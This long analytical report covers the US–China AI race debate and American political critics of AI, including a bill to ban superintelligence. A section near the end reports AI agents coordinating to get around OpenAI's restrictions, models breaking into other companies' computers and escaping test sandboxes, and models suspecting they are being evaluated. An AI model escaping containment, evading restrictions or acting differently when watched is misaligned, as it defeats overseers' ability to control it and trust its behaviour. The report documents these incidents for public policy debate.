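The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on using AI across industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking workforce. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions the subject once, in a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

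In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison is close to Mallaby's view that widespread use matters most.

A state project to reach superintelligence would probably have to pool China's scarce chips, and Transformer found no concerted government effort to do so. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that giving language models more computing power will be enough, and thinks that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world.

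Some evidence, however, suggests that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Amadori and colleagues mention a plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that the authorities warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. A government that saw AI only as an industrial technology would have less reason to worry about who talks to its engineers, though it might protect any valuable industry in this way. The investment could support either AGI or industrial uses of AI.

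### The "fiction" argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks Americans largely made up the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The strong version of the story, in which the winner gets a permanent advantage, comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how Chinese leaders describe their own aims. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain investment or lighter rules. He says there is a race to AGI, but it is mostly between American companies.

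The best evidence for the "began as" claim is a story about Sam Altman. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The Transformer article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because its author wrote a paper with him on this subject.

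Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that competition between the United States and China is inevitable for now. But they argued that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made it a national target. They also pointed to an AI safety association that Chinese scientists and policy experts launched in February 2025 with government support, and saw more room for cooperation than Americans usually assume.

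The argument is strong against the claim that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. It is weaker against the other uses of the word "race", because Huawei's chips and Airbnb's chatbot are real. The story's origin also doesn't settle whether it is still false. Even if Altman had no evidence for a Chinese project in 2017, China could start one in 2027.

### The dangers of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh that China does not yet appear to be racing, and argue that the United States should therefore avoid provoking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already doubted that a race was under way in their earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The 2026 paper adds a fuller account of what could go wrong if one began.

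To begin with, the United States might lose. At most one country can win such a race, and nothing guarantees which.

A race could also lead to war. Governments cannot easily count AI as they can missiles and planes, and tests of its abilities are unreliable. In a crisis, two countries might both believe they were stronger, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The authors also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China would hesitate to bomb each other's data centres because both have nuclear weapons. The authors think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

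They think the worst danger is that nobody would control the superintelligent system a race produced. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend, a difficulty they call the alignment problem. A race leaves less time to solve it and makes each country more secretive and less willing to work with the other on safety. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody by going ahead.

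Aschenbrenner used this same danger as a reason to race. He argued that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that for his plan to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then give way to pressure or be defeated in a war with acceptable losses. An American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

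They want the United States to do more safety research, on its own and with China, and to share what it learns. They cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side stood to gain from a nuclear accident on the other. The precedent supports sharing methods of control, but some alignment research also makes AI more useful, and a government might be less willing to share that.

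They give less support for their claim that China is not racing than for their claim that racing is dangerous. The first claim relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and covers only what China does "at any rate in public". They point out that China and the United States have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also argue that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

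### Why a lead might matter anyway

The best reply is that Beijing's present intentions are a poor guide to what it will do later. A government can change its mind in weeks, especially after a shock. China made AI a national priority soon after AlphaGo's victories, and a demonstration of far more powerful American AI could prompt a similar response. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to mobilise once it understood what was at stake, and thought it would then be "a formidable adversary". China might also already have a secret project that doesn't appear in any five-year plan.

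A lead could matter even if nobody had declared a race. If a Chinese company reached superintelligence while trying to sell better software, and could control the system, Beijing would gain the same power as if the government had planned it. On more ordinary AI, Amodei, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects that China could direct more talent and money to military uses and combine them with its large industrial base, even if the two countries had equally good systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues instead that neither country can achieve true dominance.

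This reply shows why an American government might want to stay ahead without waiting for proof of China's aims, but it is a weaker argument for haste. Even if China changed its goal overnight, it would need time to build several data centers like Colossus 2, and satellites would probably spot the construction. The United States will therefore have some warning time for as long as the chip gap lasts. Theft of models would shorten that time, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. That is a reason to guard models well, which is itself a kind of safety rule.

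### A two-country game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how good each outcome is for each country.

| | China holds back | China races |
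|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 each | United States 1, China 3 |
| **United States races** | United States 3, China 1 | 2 each |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone gets the worst result, so the choice depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance, in Washington's estimate, that China will race. The average results for the United States are then:

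- Holding back: 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*
- Racing: 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*

For either government, holding back is better than racing when 4 − 3*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, or when *p* is below one half. If Washington puts *p* at 30%, holding back is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. If it puts *p* at 60%, holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 5 − 3*p*, which is always one more than holding back. Each country should then race whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both held back.

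Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each is tempted to chase a hare. They call the second a prisoner's dilemma. The first gradually turns into the second as the payoff for racing alone rises. With a payoff of 3.5, holding back is better only if the chance that the rival races is below one third, and with a payoff of 4 it is never better.

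People who accept the dominance doctrine are in effect saying that the payoff for racing alone is 5 or more, because the winner would be permanently safe from everyone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a "trust dilemma", like the first version of the game, and that the usual reasons for racing also show why it would be dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other countries have a strong reason to attack before it is ready. The winner might also lose control of the system, or find that whoever runs it has become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. Each of these possibilities lowers the payoff for racing alone.

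Fear of losing control can change the answer. If a race between two hurried countries would end in disaster, the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 0. Racing is then worth 3 − 3*p*, and holding back is always better. This assumes that a country that holds back while the other races still gets 1. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would be equally deadly to bystanders would lower that number too, and would want above all to stop the other country from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful and argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

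The game leaves out a lot. American companies make many of the decisions, and they compete with each other as well as with China. Countries also choose repeatedly and can see what the other does between choices. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected to treating AI as a race between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The game above also has only two players, but both can gain or lose together.

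### How talk can start a race

In the first version of the game, each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to race. Suppose both initially put that chance at 30%, so both plan to hold back. American politicians then repeatedly tell voters that China is racing and that America must win. Officials in Washington hear this too, and some raise their estimate of the chance that China will race.

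Officials in Beijing are also listening. They may know that China is not racing, but they learn that Americans believe it is, and that this belief gives Washington a reason to race. They raise their estimate of the chance that the United States will race to 60%. At that level racing is worth 2.4 to China and holding back 2.2, so China races. Washington sees new data centres and takes them as proof that it was right. Both countries now get 2, which can happen even if neither lied or wanted a race.

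This is what Ó hÉigeartaigh means by calling the fiction dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a group of British experts writing for a Cambridge University project made the same argument about the arms-race image. Talk can also do damage by changing how leaders see the payoffs. A leader who hears often enough that the winner takes everything may come to believe that racing alone is worth 5, and then no reassurance about the other side will help.

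There is only a little direct evidence that this is happening. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line on "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American technology controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, though this effect comes more from American policy than from rhetoric.

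However, Americans have talked about a race since 2017, and nine years later Beijing's main AI strategy still does not mention AGI. Either Chinese leaders do not take the talk very seriously, or they do not think superintelligence is close enough to race for. The second explanation would become less reassuring as AI improves, because Chinese leaders might then respond differently to the same American speeches.

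Each country could also lower the other's estimate by letting it check what is going on. Satellite images of cooling towers can show whether a government is building anything big enough to act on its intentions, though not what those intentions are. Checking would work only in the first version of the game, where a country prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

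## What do critics on the right and the left mean when they call AI dangerous?

Fear of losing control of AI gives a government a reason not to race to build it, but few of AI's American critics started with that fear. They worried first about jobs, children and the power of a handful of companies, and some on the right also saw AI as an offence against human dignity or God. Many critics now hold several of these worries at once, which can make them sound more united than they are. For example, a parent who wants to keep chatbots away from teenagers may not care about superintelligence, and banning it would do nothing about those chatbots.

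### Lost jobs

Bannon's warning about work mainly concerns young people. He told Mitchell that people get into a profession in their twenties, and that AI "is blocking that in administrative, managerial, and lower level tech". On this view, companies give AI the routine tasks that beginners used to do, so newcomers can't get in even though people who already have jobs can keep them.

Sanders predicts much wider losses. His office warned in an October 2025 report that AI could wipe out nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). In a Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders described riding in a driverless taxi in San Francisco and argued that the owners of AI companies want to replace workers, whatever their job. He also asked how the country could "throw millions of people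 out on the street" without a plan (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*).

Sanders's remedy is partly public ownership. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies would pay for the fund, and that Americans would receive $1,000 a year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the public share at 50 percent in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. It was just as alarmed that Trump had said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some economic matters.

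Hawley shares the fear of mass unemployment but dislikes the idea of paying people who have no work. "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem," he wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. One of his bills would make companies disclose layoffs they make because of AI, Axios reported in *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). Congress would then know how many jobs had been lost to AI, but the bill wouldn't prevent the layoffs.

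The evidence so far fits Bannon's narrow claim better than Sanders's broad one. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find displacement across the whole workforce. The Banque de France similarly found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

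Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak labour market. The Stanford comparison partly accounts for this possibility, because a general slump should hurt young people in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. It cannot rule out a slump that hit the exposed occupations for reasons other than AI.

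Sanders's figure of 100 million jobs is a forecast, so employment data from 2026 cannot confirm or refute it. It is also a rough estimate, because his staff produced it by asking ChatGPT to judge from job descriptions which work AI could take over. Joe Allen, who covers AI for Bannon's *War Room* and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism, was more careful. He told Mitchell in January 2026 that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs, but that "drastic" losses would follow if companies made it more reliable. He wanted the states to "throw sand in the gears" in the meantime.

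### Harm to children

Critics of AI have a stronger case when they talk about harm to children, because they can point to particular families. At a hearing Hawley held in September 2025, Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. The family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the testimony and quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counsellor, who said it was important "that we don't beta-test on our kids".

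Hawley attributes the harm to how companies make money. In his op-ed he wrote that "profit comes from algorithms that drive engagement", regardless of the harm to people. By that reasoning, a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking late into the night makes money for its maker, which has little reason to change it without legal pressure.

Hawley's GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and require companies to check users' ages. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 22–0 in April 2026. Hawley has since complained of pressure to prevent a full Senate vote, and he sees that pressure as a sign of which companies hold power. Murphy is one of the bill's Democratic co-sponsors.

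Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wants states to regulate AI. Patheos' *AI as Political Issue* lists him with Bannon and Hawley among the right's leading opponents of AI and names his proposal, a Citizen Bill of Rights for Artificial Intelligence, which he announced in December 2025. It would let parents see their children's conversations with chatbots, require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and stop utilities from charging residents for the power needs of large data centres. DeSantis and Hawley both objected when Trump ordered the Justice Department that month to challenge state AI laws.

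Allen also worries about adults. He told Mitchell that some systems flatter users so much that they draw out "a kind of AI psychosis". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, emphasises the use of AI to make sexually explicit fake images of women and children.

Lawsuits and testimony show that a chatbot can say terrible things to a vulnerable child, but not how often this happens or what the child would have done otherwise. The Raines still have to prove their case. The argument for the GUARD Act's criminal penalties doesn't depend on such cases being common, because the penalties would apply only to companies whose products do what the bill describes. The bill's ban on AI companions for minors needs better evidence, since it would also affect children who use them without trouble.

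### Concentrated power

Many critics trace both of these harms to a few very rich owners. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, puts the AI industry's political spending at more than $185 million and gives this as the reason Congress has done so little. In his op-ed, Hawley accused the technology companies of wanting "technocratic oligarchy". He took this message to the Teamsters union in a June 2026 speech, covered in Axios's *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

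After visiting Silicon Valley in 2026, Murphy wrote that he could find very few "American values", as opposed to Chinese ones, guiding the development of AI, and that "any talk about ethical or moral AI is just whitewash". Axios quoted the post in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. If Murphy is right, it matters less which country's companies lead, because a main reason for preferring an American victory is that it would bring American values.

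Ocasio-Cortez fears the failure of AI companies as well as their success. At a hearing in November 2025, she warned of "a massive economic bubble" that could bring "2008-style threats to economic stability", according to The Independent. On this view, even people who own no AI shares and never use a chatbot could lose their jobs or savings if investors have overpaid.

Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders put much of this into one bill in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes an immediate federal halt to new AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. The safeguards would have to keep harmful products off the market, share the economic gains with workers, and prevent data centres from raising electricity prices or damaging communities and the environment. Ocasio-Cortez blamed the lack of federal law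 for several existing harms, including the immigration service's use of AI for surveillance, and said the country must "choose humanity over profit".

Data centres are convenient to regulate because developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train and run AI. A halt to construction would slow the whole industry without requiring Congress to decide which models are dangerous. But it would hold back useful AI, such as a hospital's, along with harmful AI, such as a deepfake generator, and companies could go on improving their models with the data centres they already have. They might also build abroad, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez try to prevent with a proposed ban on exporting AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

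### Casar's law and Bannon's president

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, makes much the same complaint about the companies as Bannon does, but they disagree about who should have the power to restrain those companies. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* presents both remedies.

Casar wants Congress to write limits into law and pay regulators to enforce them. His Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would ban companies from using automated systems and personal data to set a separate price or wage for each person. He has said that Delta Air Lines already sets prices this way, which the airline disputes. He also wants to abolish super PACs, because he thinks fear of AI money keeps candidates quiet about AI. He said he knew "for a fact" that consultants were advising their clients to avoid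 the subject.

Bannon wants Trump to use the power of the presidency against technology executives. He has compared the executives at Trump's second inauguration to the defeated Japanese on the deck of the battleship *Missouri* in 1945, with Trump as the general accepting their surrender. But he says the surrender never happened and the executives are now "inside the wire". The letter he signed in May 2026 asked the president for testing and approval of frontier models. It also attacked company heads as "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public", according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

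A president can act quickly, while a determined minority in the Senate can block a bill for years, but the next president can cancel this one's orders. Bannon's remedy would also give more power to an administration that he believes the companies already influence from within. He told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to the industry.

The two plans would be more alike in practice. Casar's superintelligence bill with Sanders would create a cabinet department whose head the president would choose, and Bannon's approval system would probably need an act of Congress to survive in court. The plans differ mainly in what would happen if a president sided with the industry. Casar's limits would still be law, although an unwilling administration could enforce them badly. Bannon would have little to rely on except the states, whose right to regulate AI he has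 also defended.

### Human dignity and God

Some conservatives would object to advanced AI even if it destroyed no jobs and harmed no children. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the evangelical objection is about "man's place in the cosmos." He said it starts from the belief that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them.

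Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, told Woolf he considered the AI companies' work "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He said the companies are first making an image of the human mind, and then something greater, "a de facto God". His factual premise is sound, since several companies openly say they mean to build AI that surpasses people. An experiment couldn't settle whether that is blasphemy, but Allen thinks even a committed atheist should find their work disturbing.

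Hawley criticizes transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He said in 2025 that "the transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth" (Hawley's Senate office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). If people's worth depends on their ability, then a more capable machine is worth more than they are, and ordinary people are worth the least. Hawley holds that their worth doesn't depend on ability. Compact magazine, which interviewed him in February 2026, traced his position to a Christian understanding of the individual, work and family. This also helps explain why he rejects payment without work. He sees a job as part of a person's dignity, so money cannot fully replace it.

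In a later speech, Josh Hawley told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant". By "covenant" he meant the shared moral commitments on which he says the country rests. He said that this generation would keep or break that covenant over AI, according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, from his Senate office.

Some religious critics do not want to stop AI. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers told the White House that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly". One of them, Jeff Grenell, who trains pastors, lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it, because he thinks the content should come from their own minds and hearts. A year later, Bannon's letter asked for much stricter measures, and about three dozen church leaders signed it, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government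 testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

This objection is hard to turn into a law. Michael Toscano, who directs the technology initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, suggested to Mitchell that the White House set up a working group on technology and the family and a council to bring in religious Americans. These bodies would let believers be heard but would not forbid anything. Allen doubts that politics can solve the problem and expects the outcome to depend on what the public will embrace or refuse.

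Progressives seldom call AI blasphemous, but Khanna told Axios that it "must be developed in accordance with the principles" in Pope Leo's first encyclical on the subject.

### Loss of control

Sanders took up this danger gradually. In an earlier Guardian op-ed, which his office republished as *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he raised it as a question near the end of a list. He recalled HAL, the computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked whether humans might lose control of the planet. Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people.

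By August 2026 Sanders had gone from asking to demanding. OpenAI had disclosed in July that one of its models had broken into another company's computers, and Anthropic and Meta then found that their models had also escaped their control. On 10 August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control" (Sanders, 2026). He quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up, and similar commitments that OpenAI and Meta had made in 2025. He wrote that the Senate would act if they did not.

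In September Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill has several parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- **A temporary pause.** Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.
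- **Penalties.** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".
- **Diplomacy.** The United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most people who use the word mean something far beyond that, and today's frontier models already match people at many tasks. A court that read the definition strictly might conclude that the permanent ban covers products that millions of people use.

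The ban also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as an AI's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He also complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), much as Bannon had earlier compared its regulation with that of a nail salon.

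The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not advanced by 2 December, when Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, saw the speech as an attempt to shift the political argument from economic harm to human survival.

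On the right, fear of uncontrolled AI often has an apocalyptic tone. Salon (2025) reported that Bannon has called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse, and found that right-wing critics worry especially about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and its progress runs out of control. The letter Bannon signed in 2026 warned of more concrete dangers from AI that could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. A government could reduce these dangers of misuse by testing models and keeping the worst ones off the market. But approval before release would come too late if a model escaped while its makers were still developing it, and that possibility is the best argument for Sanders's stricter remedy.

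Hawley has proposed a third approach. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he called for legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party. Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent a break-in that might cost it a billion dollars, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that would leave no court to hold the company liable.

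Sanders and Bannon disagree most about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, as Curi reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Their positions still overlap somewhat, because the data centre bill would also deny computing equipment to any country without safeguards, which could include China.

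### What the incidents and tests support

The incidents of 2026 are the strongest evidence these critics have. Sanders's office described one in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office quoted some of the messages, including "We should obey collective". The messages are chilling, but they are weak evidence about the agents' goals, since language models learn to write from human texts, including science fiction. The delay is more worrying, because it shows how poorly OpenAI was monitoring the agents.

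Test results are more mixed. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to cut a model off from other computers. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The drop suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. A 3% rate would still mean many escapes if companies ran the model millions of times under the same conditions, though real safeguards should be stronger than those in the test.

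The improvement could reflect a safer model, one that more often suspects it is being tested, or both. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This shows that companies do not fully control their current AI. To conclude that AI could cause human extinction, critics also have to argue that more capable systems will be harder to control and will have some reason to act against people. Many leading researchers believe this, but tests of today's models cannot establish it.

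### Giving control away

People could also lose control by handing it to AI. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

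Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic, so they stood to gain from the comparison. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but many decisions fall between his two cases. An AI that decides who gets a disability payment is both completing a task and doing part of a government's work. If officials hand over such decisions one at a time because the AI makes fewer mistakes, they could give up a great deal of power without anyone proposing that AI should govern. Sanders's ban would not prevent this, since software well short of superintelligence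 could make these decisions.

### The case against the warnings

Trump answers the warnings about jobs by saying that people have had such fears before and were wrong. He is largely right about the past. Machines took over most farm work and much factory work, and people found other jobs. Judging by the Canadian figures, the predicted disaster also does not seem to have begun. But displaced workers in the past could move to tasks that machines could not do, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly all such tasks. Trump himself said in May 2026 that AI would probably kill jobs, the Washington Examiner reported.

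David Sacks has made a broader attack on "doomers", his term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models were closely matched. This was a fair point about one prediction, but it does not help much with the break-ins of 2026, which required a model that could use a computer well but not one far ahead of the others. It also weakens the race argument that Sacks made as AI czar, because a lead over China matters less if nobody can get far ahead.

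Sacks blames the industry for much of the public's fear. By June 2026, after leaving his post, he was complaining that Amodei and Altman had done lasting damage to public trust by predicting huge job losses and then backing away. He wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax", according to Gizmodo. But he objected that the proposal would give the state control of AI. He told conservatives that a government could use AI to rewrite history, watch its citizens and reward approved behaviour. He said America would not have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a "CCP-style social credit system", Fortune (2026) reported.

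That is also a warning about danger, but the threat comes from the government instead of the oligarchs. It counts most against public ownership, but it also applies to any department that can refuse to approve a model, because officials could make approval depend on what the model says about them. Casar and Bannon would both need to guard against this, but Bannon's plan is more vulnerable because it leaves more to the president's discretion.

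Chastain (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, that Sanders's rules could strengthen the monopolies he opposes. An approval process could do that, since a large company can afford the lawyers and the delay. But the ban and the pause would weaken the largest companies, because only they are close to building what the bill prohibits.

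Roger McNamee, a technology investor who became a critic of the industry, accepts some of the warnings but thinks the talk of extinction is a sales pitch. He told Woolf that a language model is "a statistical process applied to historical data". He said that companies that need to raise trillions of dollars have to make it seem revolutionary, so they began to talk about "p-doom", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The only way he could see it threatening human existence was by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution.

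Companies gain when investors believe that their product is immensely powerful. But McNamee's theory does not explain why people with nothing to sell say the same, or why some employees want the government to stop the work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sanders's bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Whether a system is statistical also matters little if it can break into a company's computers.

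Sanders conceded in his December speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quoted his reply to people who call him an alarmist: "I would rather be safe than sorry." This reasoning works if a pause would do little harm compared with the disaster it might prevent. A pause would delay whatever medical advances AI could bring, and if only the United States paused, other countries could continue. Sanders proposes a treaty with China to address the second problem. Trump, whose government would have to negotiate the treaty, told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

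## How did political opponents come to share the same warning?

Fifteen months before Trump spoke to the United Nations, Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a measure his administration wanted, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The fight over it in the summer of 2025 put Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side, and AI safety groups have since tried to keep such political opponents together with a series of joint statements.

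### The ten-year ban on state laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the ban on state AI laws in 2024. House Republicans wrote it into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the House added an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties.

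The provision attracted little attention at first. Greene voted for the bill and then said she would have voted no if she had known the ban was in it. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it.

Hawley was among the first senators to object to the ban. In NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*, he asked why a party of individual rights would stop states from protecting people's personal data and artists' work. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, answered with the race argument that a "hodgepodge" of state laws would slow AI development and give America's adversaries "a leg up". Most of the Republican senators NOTUS spoke to liked the ban's aim, even if they had not yet studied the wording.

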